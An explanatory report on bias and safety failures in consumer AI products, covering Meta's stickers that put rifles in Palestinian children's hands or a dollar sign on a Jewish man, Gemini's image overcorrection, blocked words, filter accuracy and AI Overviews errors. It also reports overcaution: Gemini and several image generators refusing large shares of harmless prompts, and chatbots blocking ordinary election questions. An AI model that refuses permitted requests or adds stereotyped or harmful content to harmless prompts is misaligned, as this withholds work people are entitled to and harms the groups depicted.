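Meta did some safety work on its image models. *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the base model, mentions balanced training data, evaluation sets for biased and offensive output, and "multiple hours of redteaming", but gives no results. It also warns that problems from the first round of training may survive later fine-tuning. Meta says that people labelled generated images for safety and potential bias as well as quality, again without figures. Meta's *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023) reports thousands of hours of stress-testing for its chatbots, though this may not be the same sort of work as the red-teaming of Emu. The Emu team's findings also applied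 only to Emu, and the sticker model was a different model after further training on 21 million hashtag images.

### Stickers in Messenger and WhatsApp

The first stickers to cause embarrassment, in October 2023, showed what users had asked for. The Independent's *Facebook’s new AI sticker tool generates ‘completely unhinged’ images* reports that Pier-Olivier Desbiens, an artist in Montreal, posted results from prompts such as "Waluigi rifle", "child soldier", "Karl Marx large breasts" and "Trudeau buttocks". Waluigi is a Nintendo character, and Justin Trudeau was then Canada's prime minister. Desbiens also got Elmo from *Sesame Street* with a knife, and other users' stickers included Hillary Clinton in jail, according to Vice's *Meta’s Deranged AI-Generated Stickers Include Waluigi with a Gun, Child Soldiers*. Vice's reporters did not have the feature and could not repeat the tests.

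These stickers show that the filters let through weapons, nudity and real politicians. They aren't evidence about learned associations, since someone who types "Waluigi rifle" is asking for a rifle. Most are better described as moderation failures than as alignment failures in the sense used here, because the users were testing the tool's limits and it gave them what they typed.

A month later, the Guardian found that WhatsApp's sticker maker drew guns for prompts that didn't mention them, according to NDTV's *WhatsApp's AI Shows Palestinian Children With Guns And Israelis With Books*. "Muslim boy Palestine" produced four pictures of children, one of them a boy with a rifle resembling an AK-47. "Palestine" alone produced a hand holding a gun. "Israeli boy" produced children playing football and reading. Even "Israel army" and "Israeli defence forces" produced only soldiers smiling or praying,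 without guns.

NDTV says that a number of users got the same result, while Digital Watch's *Whatsapp’s AI image generator shows boy holding a gun-like firearm* says that results varied between users. Both can be true if the system samples its images at random. If a quarter of the stickers for a prompt contain a gun, about 32% of testers who generate a set of four will see no gun and might doubt the other reports.

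One armed boy among four pictures is very weak evidence about the rate, which could be anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. The stronger evidence is that the same contrast appeared across several prompts, together with Meta's response. *WhatsApp’s sticker creator generates image of armed child for prompts including ‘Palestine’* (Arab News, 2023) reports that Meta employees had already raised the problem internally and that the company told the Guardian it was aware of the issue and addressing it. The spokesperson otherwise repeated a sentence from the launch material about models returning "inaccurate or inappropriate outputs", which Vice had also received a month earlier.

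OECD's *WhatsApp AI Sticker Generator Produces Biased, Harmful Images for Palestinian Prompts*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists more than two dozen news articles. That is more than the number of independent tests, because NDTV, Arab News and Digital Watch were all retelling the Guardian's test.

In August 2024, typing "Jew" into WhatsApp's AI sticker generator produced a man holding a dollar sign. Jewish Insider's *WhatsApp’s AI-powered sticker generator advances antisemitic stereotypes* reports that his skin colour and clothing changed with each attempt but the dollar sign stayed. The prompts "Christian" and "Muslim" produced no negative stereotypes. The test was better than most because the reporters repeated the prompt and changed only the group. Meta apologised for the error and said it had fixed the problem as soon as it identified it.

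The dollar sign appeared nine months after the guns, in the same feature and in response to the same kind of prompt. If the company had responded to the first case by testing a prompt for every large religious group a few times, it would very probably have found the second, and Jewish Insider's account suggests that one attempt would have been enough.

### Mixed couples in Meta's image tool

Image generators can also leave out details that the prompt specifies. In April 2024, a reporter for The Verge tried dozens of times to get Instagram's image generator to draw an Asian person with a white friend or spouse, using prompts such as "Asian man and white wife". It succeeded once and otherwise drew two Asian people, according to *Meta’s AI image generator can’t imagine an Asian man with a white woman* (2024). Replacing "white" with "Caucasian" made no difference. The prompt "Asian woman with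 Black friend" produced two Asian women, although "African American friend" worked better.

The reporter also noticed that the tool added details her prompts had not specified. The women were always young, while several of the men were older. Unless she specified South Asian, the women were also light-skinned and looked East Asian. The tool gave South Asian women what looked like a bindi and a sari. For a wedding, it dressed the bride in what looked like a cross between a Chinese qipao and a Japanese kimono.

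CNN got much the same results a day later, as Thorbecke reports in *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*. Requests for a Black woman with a white husband returned Black couples, and a request for a Black woman with an Asian friend returned two Black women. The tool refused the prompt "interracial couple". It did draw a Black Jewish man with his Asian wife and, after many attempts, some other mixed couples.

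The tool's behaviour changed while Thorbecke was testing it. The Verge's *AI-generated Asians were briefly unavailable on Instagram* (2024) reports that, for a time that day, its reporter got error messages for any prompt with an Asian person in it, even "Asian woman smiling", and also for "Latino man in suit" and "African American man in suit". Within about forty minutes simple prompts worked again, but prompts for mixed couples still produced two Asian people. Meta never told her what had happened. On 10 April, a week after the first report, several of the prompts that had failed now worked and others still did not, according to NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together*. One success in dozens of tries followed by several in a short retest is unlikely to be luck, so Meta had probably changed something.

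### Documented and inferred causes

The outputs are well documented, and Meta acknowledged the sticker cases, but the causes are mostly inferred. Meta did not say in its published replies which part of the system was at fault in any of these cases. At launch, it warned more generally that models may "exacerbate stereotypes" they learn from training data, and its longer report adds that a mismatch between online data and the real world can skew sex and skin tone in the output.

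Training data alone doesn't explain why "Palestine" produced guns and "Israel army" didn't. Many news photographs captioned "Palestine" show armed conflict, and a model trained on captions would connect the two, but photographs of the Israeli army show plenty of weapons as well. A safeguard that softened prompts with military words but ignored "Palestine" would produce the observed pattern, as would a prompt enhancer that wrote cheerful scenes for one group and grim ones for the other. Meta could have distinguished these explanations by reading the expanded prompts, if it kept them, but nobody outside the company could.

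It is also unclear which model added the dollar sign. Jewish Insider reports that Llama 3, a newer language model, powered the stickers, and quotes an investor, Grant Silow, who wondered where the breakdown with Llama 3 was. If the feature still worked like the published system, the language model might have written "holding a dollar sign" into the prompt, much as the earlier one gave the puppy a heart. Or it might have written a harmless prompt, and the image model added the dollar sign because of an association it had learned. In that case, retraining the language model would not fix the problem.

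A competing explanation for the failures with mixed couples has little to do with race. Image models of the time often failed to keep two subjects apart. Meta had warned in its report seven months earlier that a request for a pen and a pencil might produce two pens or two pencils, and the leopard with the wolf's head is a more striking example of the same fault. The failures that The Verge and CNN describe fit this explanation fairly well, because in nearly all of them both people took on the race that the prompt named first. For example, "Asian woman with Black friend" produced two Asian women, and the reverse order produced two Black women.

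Bias could still have made the errors worse. The failing prompts that the two outlets quote never put the white person first, so it is unclear whether "white man with Asian wife" would also have produced two white people. Reversing the order would help to answer that, as would asking for pairs with no social meaning, such as a man in a red hat beside a man in a blue one. If the hats came out right and the couples did not, mixing up subjects would be a poor explanation. Neither explanation accounts for the young women and old men, which the model added unprompted.

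### Earlier and later measurements

Researchers and journalists had described such defaults before Meta released its stickers. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* cites a 2023 Bloomberg analysis by Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass, which found that the widely used image model Stable Diffusion drew chief executives as white men and rarely drew women as doctors, lawyers or judges. It drew men with dark skin as criminals and women with dark skin as fast-food workers. These findings come from early models and are weak evidence of the rates in current ones. Developers who tried to correct such defaults sometimes overcorrected, most famously with Google's Gemini in early 2024.

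The older work shows that Meta could have known where to look for problems. The company's own launch report describes the fault, using the example of a nurse, so the sticker incidents were new cases of a known problem.

Apple's Image Playground makes cartoon pictures on iPhones, iPads and Macs. In February 2025 the machine learning scientist Jochem Gietema gave it a photo of his face and varied the prompt. In some of the results his skin became much darker and his hair changed, even though the photo showed what he looked like, according to iDownloadBlog's *Image Playground exhibits racial biases when generating AI images from prompts* (2025). Apple had limited the feature to two drawing styles, animation and illustration, which iDownloadBlog describes as a way to minimise bias. A cartoon style makes a fake picture less believable, but it doesn't remove the association between a word and a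 skin colour.

Gietema's test used one face, so it shows that the fault exists but not how common it is. Nearly all the incidents here have the same limitation, because reporters typed a handful of prompts, kept the striking results and seldom recorded how many pictures they had made.

### Testing with paired prompts

A better test uses two prompts that differ only in the group they name, such as "Palestinian boy" and "Israeli boy". The tester runs each prompt many times and compares the shares of pictures that contain, say, a weapon. If the shares are *q*₁ and *q*₂, the difference is *q*₁ − *q*₂. With *n* pictures per prompt, its standard error is √([*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) + *q*₂(1 − *q*₂)]/*n*).

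Twenty pictures per prompt are enough to find a common fault. If a quarter of the pictures contain a gun, the chance of seeing at least one in twenty is 99.7%. If two groups had equal true rates, a difference as large as five guns in twenty pictures for one and none for the other would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. Twenty pictures are far too few for rarer faults. If 1% of pictures contain a gun, the chance of seeing one in twenty is only 18%, and twenty pictures without a gun rule out only rates above about 14%. To reliably detect a difference between 1% and 0.1%, the tester needs around 1,050 pictures per group.

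Comparing paired prompts avoids having to decide beforehand what the correct picture is, which can be very hard for a single prompt. If pictures for "married couple" had to match the US population, about 19% of the opposite-sex couples shown should be mixed, according to the 2022 census figure that Thorbecke quotes. Under the same rule, most pictures for "nurse" would show women, which is the stereotype Meta wanted to counteract. Companies have to choose a policy here, and they can't settle that choice by measurement. But hardly anyone would defend a policy of giving guns only to boys of one nationality.

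A sticker maker that put weapons in pictures of Israeli and Palestinian boys equally often would pass the paired test, so the company also needs an absolute limit on weapons in pictures of children. Some prompts also have no natural partner. "Palestine" and "Israel" differ in more than the group they refer to, and news coverage of the two places may differ as well. That could explain how a model learned to associate Palestine with weapons, but it is a poor defence of the product, since a person who types "Muslim boy Palestine" in a family chat isn't asking for a sticker that reflects news coverage.

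The results also depend on who or what does the counting. Raters will mostly agree on whether a sticker contains a gun, but they will agree less on the race of a cartoon figure, which has no race beyond what the viewer sees. Software is faster, but an image classifier trained on the same sort of online pictures as the generator may be more likely to report a gun in some people's hands than in others'. This could create a false difference between groups or hide a real one. Human raters should therefore check a random sample from each group, including pictures in which the software found no gun.

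### The size of a full grid

Testers cannot rely on thinking of "Palestinian" and "Jew" in advance, so they need a systematic list. If a company combined each of 200 words for nationalities, religions, ethnic groups and other identities with each of 50 roles, such as "boy", "doctor" and "soldier", it would have 10,000 prompts. In 40 languages it would have 400,000 prompts, and generating 20 pictures for each would produce 8 million pictures.

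Reviewing 8 million pictures would take far longer than generating them. A feature with a billion uses a day handles that many in under twelve minutes. If three raters each spent ten seconds on every picture, as a panel like the one in the sticker study might, they would need about 67,000 hours in total, or more than 30 years of full-time work for one person.

The company doesn't need to test most of the grid in a first pass. The worst reported cases came from an identity word alone or with very little else, so the company can start by testing each of the 200 words by itself in all 40 languages. It can then test the combinations with roles in one language, along with a random sample of those combinations in the other languages in case the results differ.

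| Part of the test | Prompts | Pictures at 20 per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Each identity word alone, in 40 languages | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| Each identity word with each role, in English | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Random 1% of the full grid | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 22,000 | 440,000 |

This is 5.5% of the full grid. If software flags 2% of the pictures for content such as weapons, money or nudity, people would need to review those 8,800, plus perhaps 10,000 unflagged ones to check the software. With three raters each spending ten seconds on every picture, the review would take about 160 hours of work in total.

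The company can also reduce the work by starting with four pictures per prompt and making the other sixteen only where something looks suspicious. If a prompt produces a fault in one picture out of four on average, the first batch would miss it about a third of the time. But an association that appears across many prompts, such as "Palestinian boy", "Palestinian doctor" and "Palestinian baker", would still stand out when testers combine the results. The company can also run the prompt enhancer without generating pictures and search its text for words like "gun" or "dollar", since text takes much less work to produce and check. But a clean result clears only the enhancer, because the image model can still add a gun by itself.

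A large grid also produces false alarms. If testers compare 10,000 prompts with their counterparts and accept a one-in-twenty chance of error in each comparison, they could find up to about 500 apparent differences in a system that has none. They should make new pictures for every suspicious prompt and keep only the differences that turn up again.

Mixed couples need a separate, much smaller grid. Ten groups give 90 ordered pairs, counting "Asian man with white wife" and "white man with Asian wife" separately. At 20 pictures each, that is 1,800, or 3,600 with the sexes also swapped. One person could look through those in a working day or two.

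The reduced grid would miss a stereotype that appears only for one identity in one role in one language, unless the random sample included it, but the company can add such cases as users report them. In return, the test is small enough to rerun whenever the company changes the language model, the image model or a filter. Testing only once, before launch, would not have been enough for WhatsApp, whose stickers began with technology from Llama 2 and were using Llama 3 by the time the man with the dollar sign appeared.

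## Repairs by prompt rewriting, blocked words and filters

When Meta said it had fixed the sticker with the dollar sign, it didn't say how. A company can fix such an output by changing the instructions that rewrite users' prompts, adding words to a blocklist, tightening an output filter, or retraining the model. Only retraining changes the model, so the other repairs leave in place the association that produced the bad output.

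The hypothetical sticker maker draws cheerful cartoons for "hospice". Its developers could tell the rewriting model to ask for a calm scene whenever a prompt concerns illness, or they could block the word. They could also filter out cheerful pictures on sad subjects, though the filter would have to compare each picture with its prompt. Or they could collect gentle drawings for such words and train the image model on them.

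| Repair | Time it can take | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Hours to days | The text that reaches the model | The model's associations, which show up again when the new instruction doesn't fit |
| Blocklist | Minutes to hours | Which words get an answer | The same fault under any word not on the list |
| Output filter | Hours for a new threshold, weeks for a new filter | Which outputs users see | The rate at which the model produces bad outputs |
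| Retraining | Weeks to months | What the model tends to produce | Older associations that survive the new training |

Retraining typically fixes only isolated problems, because training data is limited and fine-tuning is expensive, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *OVERT*, a study of image generators that refuse harmless requests. The company also has to test everything again afterwards, since retraining may have changed answers that were fine before.

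### Gemini's images of people

At the start of February 2024, Google began letting users of Gemini, its chatbot app, generate pictures of people with its Imagen 2 model. It switched this feature off about three weeks later, after users got results such as people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, Associated Press). Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained the failure on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

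The team had tuned the feature to avoid known failings of image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and pictures of real people. They also wanted it to work for users all over the world. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players may well want to see a range of people, not all of the same ethnicity. But the tuning, he wrote, "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in a particular historical setting.

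Prompts about historical people are harder to fix. A rule against altering prompts that name an ethnicity would fix the white veterinarian case, but it wouldn't cover "German soldier, 1943", which names none. That prompt is as underspecified as "nurse", but the historical context determines most of the missing details, so the system has to work out what the words refer to before it adds any variety. Tests on a list of occupations would probably have shown the feature working as Google intended, and testers needed prompts for which variety is a mistake to find the fault.

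The model also became "way more cautious than we intended", in Raghavan's words, and refused some harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive. He did not say why, or whether "tuning" meant retraining the model or changing the instructions sent with each request. Pichai told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024).

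In August 2024, six months after pausing the feature, Google again let Gemini generate pictures of people, using a new model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* announced an early-access version for paying subscribers, starting in English. The company excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, all depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. It mentioned improved evaluation sets and red-teaming but gave no results.

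In October, free Gemini users got Imagen 3 but still could not make pictures of people without a $19.99-a-month subscription, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reports that they later began to get that feature.

### Words that companies blocked

The longest-running block is on a Google Photos feature that labels pictures rather than generating them. In 2015, when the app was new, it grouped pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer, and a Black friend under the heading "Gorillas". A Google executive answered Alciné's tweet about it within about two hours, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Google then stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.

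More than two years later, WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported a test of the app on a collection of 40,000 images. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it had blocked all four words. Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked. By May 2023 the block had grown to cover them too, and lemurs were the only primates the app could find, according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023).

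Two former Google employees told the Times that the training data had contained too few photos of Black people, and that the company had not asked enough employees to try the feature before launch. Blocking a word corrects neither mistake, though Google may have corrected them since. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, suspected that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but feared the damage from another error. While the word was blocked, nobody outside the companies could check whether the software had improved.

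A block on election questions in India was worse for users. In April 2024, during the general election, Meta was testing its Meta AI chatbot with some Indian users of WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. Inc42's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Blocking Poll-Related Queries In India Amid Ongoing General Elections* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the company was restricting certain election-related keywords. When a reporter asked "when is the election in New Delhi", the chatbot linked to the Election Commission's website instead of giving a date (Singh, 2024, *I used Meta AI on WhatsApp*). It did explain what a Lok Sabha (lower house of parliament) election is.

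Singh also got the link when asking about parties, but Inc42 found that questions about parties still worked. Meta may have extended the list in the few days between the two reports, or the list may have covered only some names.

Meta removed its restrictions on election-related queries in India in June, after the election, according to Digital Watch's *Meta and Google adopt different approaches to election-related query restrictions in India*. Google kept its limits on Gemini's election answers, which it had begun introducing in March "out of an abundance of caution", according to a company blog post quoted by Infosecurity Magazine.

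Microsoft blocked words in Copilot Designer, an image tool based on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, after one of its engineers complained in public. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead, had spent three months trying to get someone to address problems with it. Microsoft first told him to take his findings to OpenAI. In December 2023 he posted a letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, and a manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded he delete it. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. O'Brien quotes his complaint that the prompt "car accident" alone sometimes produced an image that included a sexually objectified woman.

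Two days later, Microsoft's AI image generator was refusing "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). "Four twenty" is slang for cannabis but also a time of day, and millions of Americans use the other two phrases to describe their views on abortion. Microsoft warned users in the refusal notice that "even safe content can be blocked by mistake", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing*.

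None of these blocked words relates to car accidents. After the change, CNBC still got images of women in revealing clothes on top of wrecked cars when it asked for an "automobile accident". The tool once refused that phrase from Windows Central's reporter, then accepted a slightly different wording. A prompt blocklist could have stopped those images only by refusing everyone who wanted a picture of a car accident. The tool added harmful content to a harmless prompt, as WhatsApp's sticker maker did when it drew a child holding a rifle.

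### The case for a temporary blocklist

Margaret Mitchell, who helped found an AI ethics group at Google and worked with the Photos team after the 2015 incident, supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". Speaking to the Times, she weighed how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of getting it wrong again, which is a persuasive argument for a photo album.

Blocking a word is often the better choice in the short run. At a billion uses a day, the hypothetical sticker maker receives the word "hospice" 5,000 times a day and draws something unacceptable half the time. Blocking the word prevents 2,500 bad stickers a day. It also prevents 2,500 acceptable ones, but those users can type something else. If retraining takes eight weeks, the block prevents 140,000 bad stickers in that time.

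Blocking "Palestine" would have been a much worse trade-off. It would have stopped the pictures of rifles, but it would also have refused everyone who wanted a flag or a map, and offering stickers for "Israel" but not for "Palestine" would have been a new insult. Words for groups of people are therefore poor candidates for a blocklist, even when the model handles them badly. If a picture is dangerous enough to need an immediate repair, switching off the whole feature at least treats everyone the same.

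A temporary block also needs a condition for ending it. Meta's election block could end once the votes were in, but Google Photos had no similar end point for its block on ape labels. Google told the Times in 2023 that the benefit of labelling apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Mitchell made the same argument, but only "for a while". Without that limit, the block can remain indefinitely, since few users miss the label and the company would take all the blame for another mistake. A company can guard against this by setting a review date when it blocks a word and deciding then which test result would let it lift the block.

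### How many blocks are correct

Filters can evaluate a whole request or picture instead of looking for single words, but because harmful requests are rare, most of what they flag is harmless, as with a detector for signs of psychosis. Suppose an app receives a billion requests, one in 10,000 of which is harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the 100,000 harmful requests misses 5,000. If it also wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests, that adds about 5 million blocks. Only 95,000 of its roughly 5.09 million blocks, or 1.9%, are correct.

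The share of a filter's blocks that are correct is *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*b*), where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful requests the filter catches and *b* is the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocks. When *h* is tiny, even a small *b* can make most blocks wrong. If 1 in 10,000 requests were harmful, a filter that caught all of them but also blocked 0.5% of harmless requests would be correct in only about 2% of its blocks.

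| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Number per billion requests | Correct blocks, if the filter catches 95% of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 million | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 5 million | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 500,000 | 16% |
| 0.005% | 50,000 | 66% |

Five million wrong blocks in a billion harmless requests may be tolerable for stickers. At that rate, one request in 200 fails, so a person who makes ten stickers a day would be wrongly refused about once every three weeks. Most people would accept that small annoyance to keep sexual pictures of children out of the app. The same rate is harder to defend in a chatbot that people ask about a medicine or a lump, because a refusal may mean they don't get help.

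Developers can improve the ratio by using two filters in a row. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a filter that runs inside the model it protects, proposes scoring all traffic with little compute and passing only the flagged items to a slower model that reasons about each one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the slower model confirms 95% of the harmful requests it receives and releases 98% of the harmless ones. Wrong blocks drop from 5 million to about 100,000, and almost half of all blocks are now correct. Misses rise from 5,000 to 9,750 because each filter lets some harmful requests through. The gain will be smaller if both models make the same mistakes, which is likely if they learned from similar data.

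### Why short prompts are harder to filter

A filter that reads only the prompt has to treat identical prompts the same way. Long prompts are rarely identical, but thousands of people type the same single word into a sticker maker for different reasons. Suppose 100,000 people type "knife" in a day, and 100 of them want to frighten a classmate while the rest want a sticker about dinner. The filter can either refuse them all, wrongly blocking 99,900 people, or allow them all and miss the 100. A better prompt filter wouldn't help, because the prompt contains no other information.

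Checking the picture adds only limited protection, because the same cartoon knife can go to a cook or to a frightened child, and only the conversation around it distinguishes the two cases. The app could send the filter the earlier messages in the chat, but many users would not accept that loss of privacy for a sticker.

Longer prompts help only if the filter uses the extra words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) points out that a filter that concentrates on alarming terms and ignores their context will flag harmless requests. Two of the image generators that Cheng and colleagues tested refused a prompt for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game *Minecraft*, although the game's name makes it clear that nobody will get hurt. The ability to understand context doesn't help a filter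 with a one-word prompt, because there is no context to use.

### Measured accuracy and over-refusal

Recent filters are good but far less accurate than an app handling a billion requests a day would need. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, compared a new filter of that name, from the AI company Reflection, with seven other models. They used F1, a common score that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. On users' requests, Iris Content Guard scored 88.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 88.5%.

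A company that chose between Iris Content Guard and DeepSeek by F1 alone could easily miss how much they differ when false alarms are limited. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag at most 5% of safe items, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek only 46.6%. Models that reason before giving a verdict tend to rate items as either almost certainly safe or almost certainly harmful, so raising the threshold removes many correct flags along with the wrong ones.

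For responses, the new filter caught 93.2% under the same limit, and the next best model caught 65.7%. A filter has more information when it can read the answer as well as the question. These results come from the developer's own benchmark and safety policy, on which the filter had also been trained, so it had an advantage over the other models. Ovalle and colleagues warn that the false alarm rate may differ on real traffic and advise companies to set thresholds using their own conversations.

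Even a 5% limit on false alarms would allow 50 million of them in a billion requests. Iris Content Guard is meant to pick out logged conversations for people to review, where a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but the user still gets an answer. To block requests as they arrive, it would need a much stricter threshold for flagging them, and would then catch fewer harmful ones.

Filters differ widely in how many harmful questions they miss and how many harmless ones they block. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three filters placed in front of models that answer medical questions. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical ones and ShieldGemma 1.3%. OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost no harmless questions, but it blocked only 46% of the harmful ones.

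Filters do worse when requests include pictures. In *PGuard*'s comparison, the best average F1 for users' requests was 0.836 on text and 0.741 on pictures combined with text. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.474 on the combination. The tests used pictures that people send to a model rather than ones it generates, but a filter for generated stickers has to judge much the same things.

The visible drawback of this caution is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Cheng and colleagues gave image generators up to 1,800 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and a similar number of harmful ones. They counted a harmful prompt as handled safely if the system refused it or at least two of three AI judges found nothing harmful in the picture.

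| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

The researchers chose prompts that another model tended to refuse, so these rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see. Companies have also since replaced most of these systems, so the comparisons between systems are more useful than the rates. Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely generally refused more harmless ones, which Cheng and colleagues call a fundamental trade-off. But DALL-E 3, used through the developer interface, handled harmful prompts more safely than FLUX1.1-Pro and Imagen 3 and also refused fewer harmless ones. Companies therefore have some room to improve on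 one measure without doing worse on the other.

The two DALL-E 3 rows are for the same model. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used stricter filters in ChatGPT because of its broad public audience. In 2024, Jones similarly told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems in Microsoft's Copilot Designer. A refusal rate measured on one product is therefore poor evidence about another, even if both use the same model.

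On prompts about illegal activities, two systems refused a larger share of harmless prompts than harmful ones. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%.

Cheng and colleagues also tried prompt rewriting to reduce over-refusal. A language model reworded the harmless prompts, either by adding a safe context, such as a science lesson, or by replacing the alarming words. For prompts about illegal activities, Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 48% to 2%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. FLUX1.1-Pro, which checks the finished picture instead of the words, still refused 46% of the reworded prompts.

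## Summaries and answers that users did not request

Most people who see an AI summary above their search results or on their phone's lock screen did not ask for one. The company's software generates it when they search or receive a message. In contrast, someone who types "knife" into a sticker maker has requested a sticker.

### How automatic summaries work

Software determines whether a user sees a summary. Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems rate it as "additive to classic Search", and often shows none, according to *AI features and your website*, its guide for site owners.

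Next, the system collects material. Google may run several related searches at once and draw on the pages they find, while a phone uses whatever messages have arrived. This goes wrong when there is little to find. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post ranking himself first in a made-up hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google's answer listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating, according to *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Google replied that most such examples come from searches people wouldn't actually make.

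A language model then compresses the material and can easily drop a word that limits a claim. According to the BBC, an Apple summary of a New York Times alert in November 2024 reportedly read "Netanyahu arrested", although the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Compression can also combine facts about different people. Microsoft's Bing search engine merged the biography of Jeffery Battle, an Air Force veteran, with that of Jeffrey Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban, according to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*. The veteran sued for defamation. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) uses the term "entity conflation" for this kind of error, in which every fact may be true of somebody.

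Companies display AI summaries and answers under names that readers know. AI Overviews appear under Google's name, and Forrester notes that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Apple's summaries of news alerts appeared under the publisher's name, so readers blamed the publisher for Apple's mistakes.

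### AI Overviews in May 2024

Before launching AI Overviews, Google tested them in Search Labs, its programme for experiments. It also red-teamed them, ran samples of typical searches and switched the feature on for a share of live traffic. In May 2024 it released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Liz Reid, the head of Search, expected them to reach hundreds of millions of people within a week, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*.

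Users soon posted strange answers, including one that suggested "non-toxic glue" to make cheese stick to pizza and another that passed on advice, supposedly from geologists, to eat one rock a day. Google's *AI Overviews*, a post published soon afterwards, traces the glue suggestion to discussion forums, where people post sarcastic advice. The rock advice came from a satirical article that had also appeared on the website of a geological software company. Hardly any other page dealt with the question, and practically nobody had asked it before, a situation Google calls a "data void". The company added that many screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy.

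In both cases the model seems to have followed its source fairly closely. Google had designed overviews to contain only information backed up by top search results, which limits invention but doesn't help when the top result is a joke. A sample of typical searches was also unlikely to include one about eating rocks. Testers would probably have found the fault before launch if they had instead taken satirical articles from Google's index and searched for the questions raised in them.

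Google made more than a dozen changes, such as improving its detection of nonsensical queries, limiting the use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead, and tightening the rules on when overviews appear, including for health. These changes mostly affect whether an overview appears and which pages it draws on, rather than how the model writes. By early June, overviews appeared for under 15% of queries, down from 84% in the trial version, according to BrightEdge data in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Shows For Only 15% Queries, Down From 84%* (2024). Much of that drop may have come before launch, so it is weak evidence of the changes' effect.

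### One violation in seven million queries

In the same post, Google said that overviews broke its content rules for fewer than one in every 7 million "unique queries" that produced an overview. This rate covers only overviews that are potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules. It excludes ordinary factual errors, such as the wrong year for a museum's opening, though people could easily mistake it for an error rate. Google gave no number for wrong answers and wrote only that accuracy was on par with featured snippets, an older feature that displays key information from a web page above the results. Testers later found that 9% of answers to hard factual questions were wrong. At that rate, 7 million answers would include 630,000 wrong ones.

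Google's figure is also based on "unique queries", so a query counts once however many people type it. Suppose people make 70 million searches using 7 million different queries, every search shows an overview, and a single query produces a harmful one. By Google's measure, the rate is one in 7 million. If people typed that query 100,000 times, one in 700 of the overviews they saw was harmful. If only one person typed it, the rate per overview is one in 70 million. Google also counted only the violations it found, and did not explain how it looked for them.

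### Health answers in 2026

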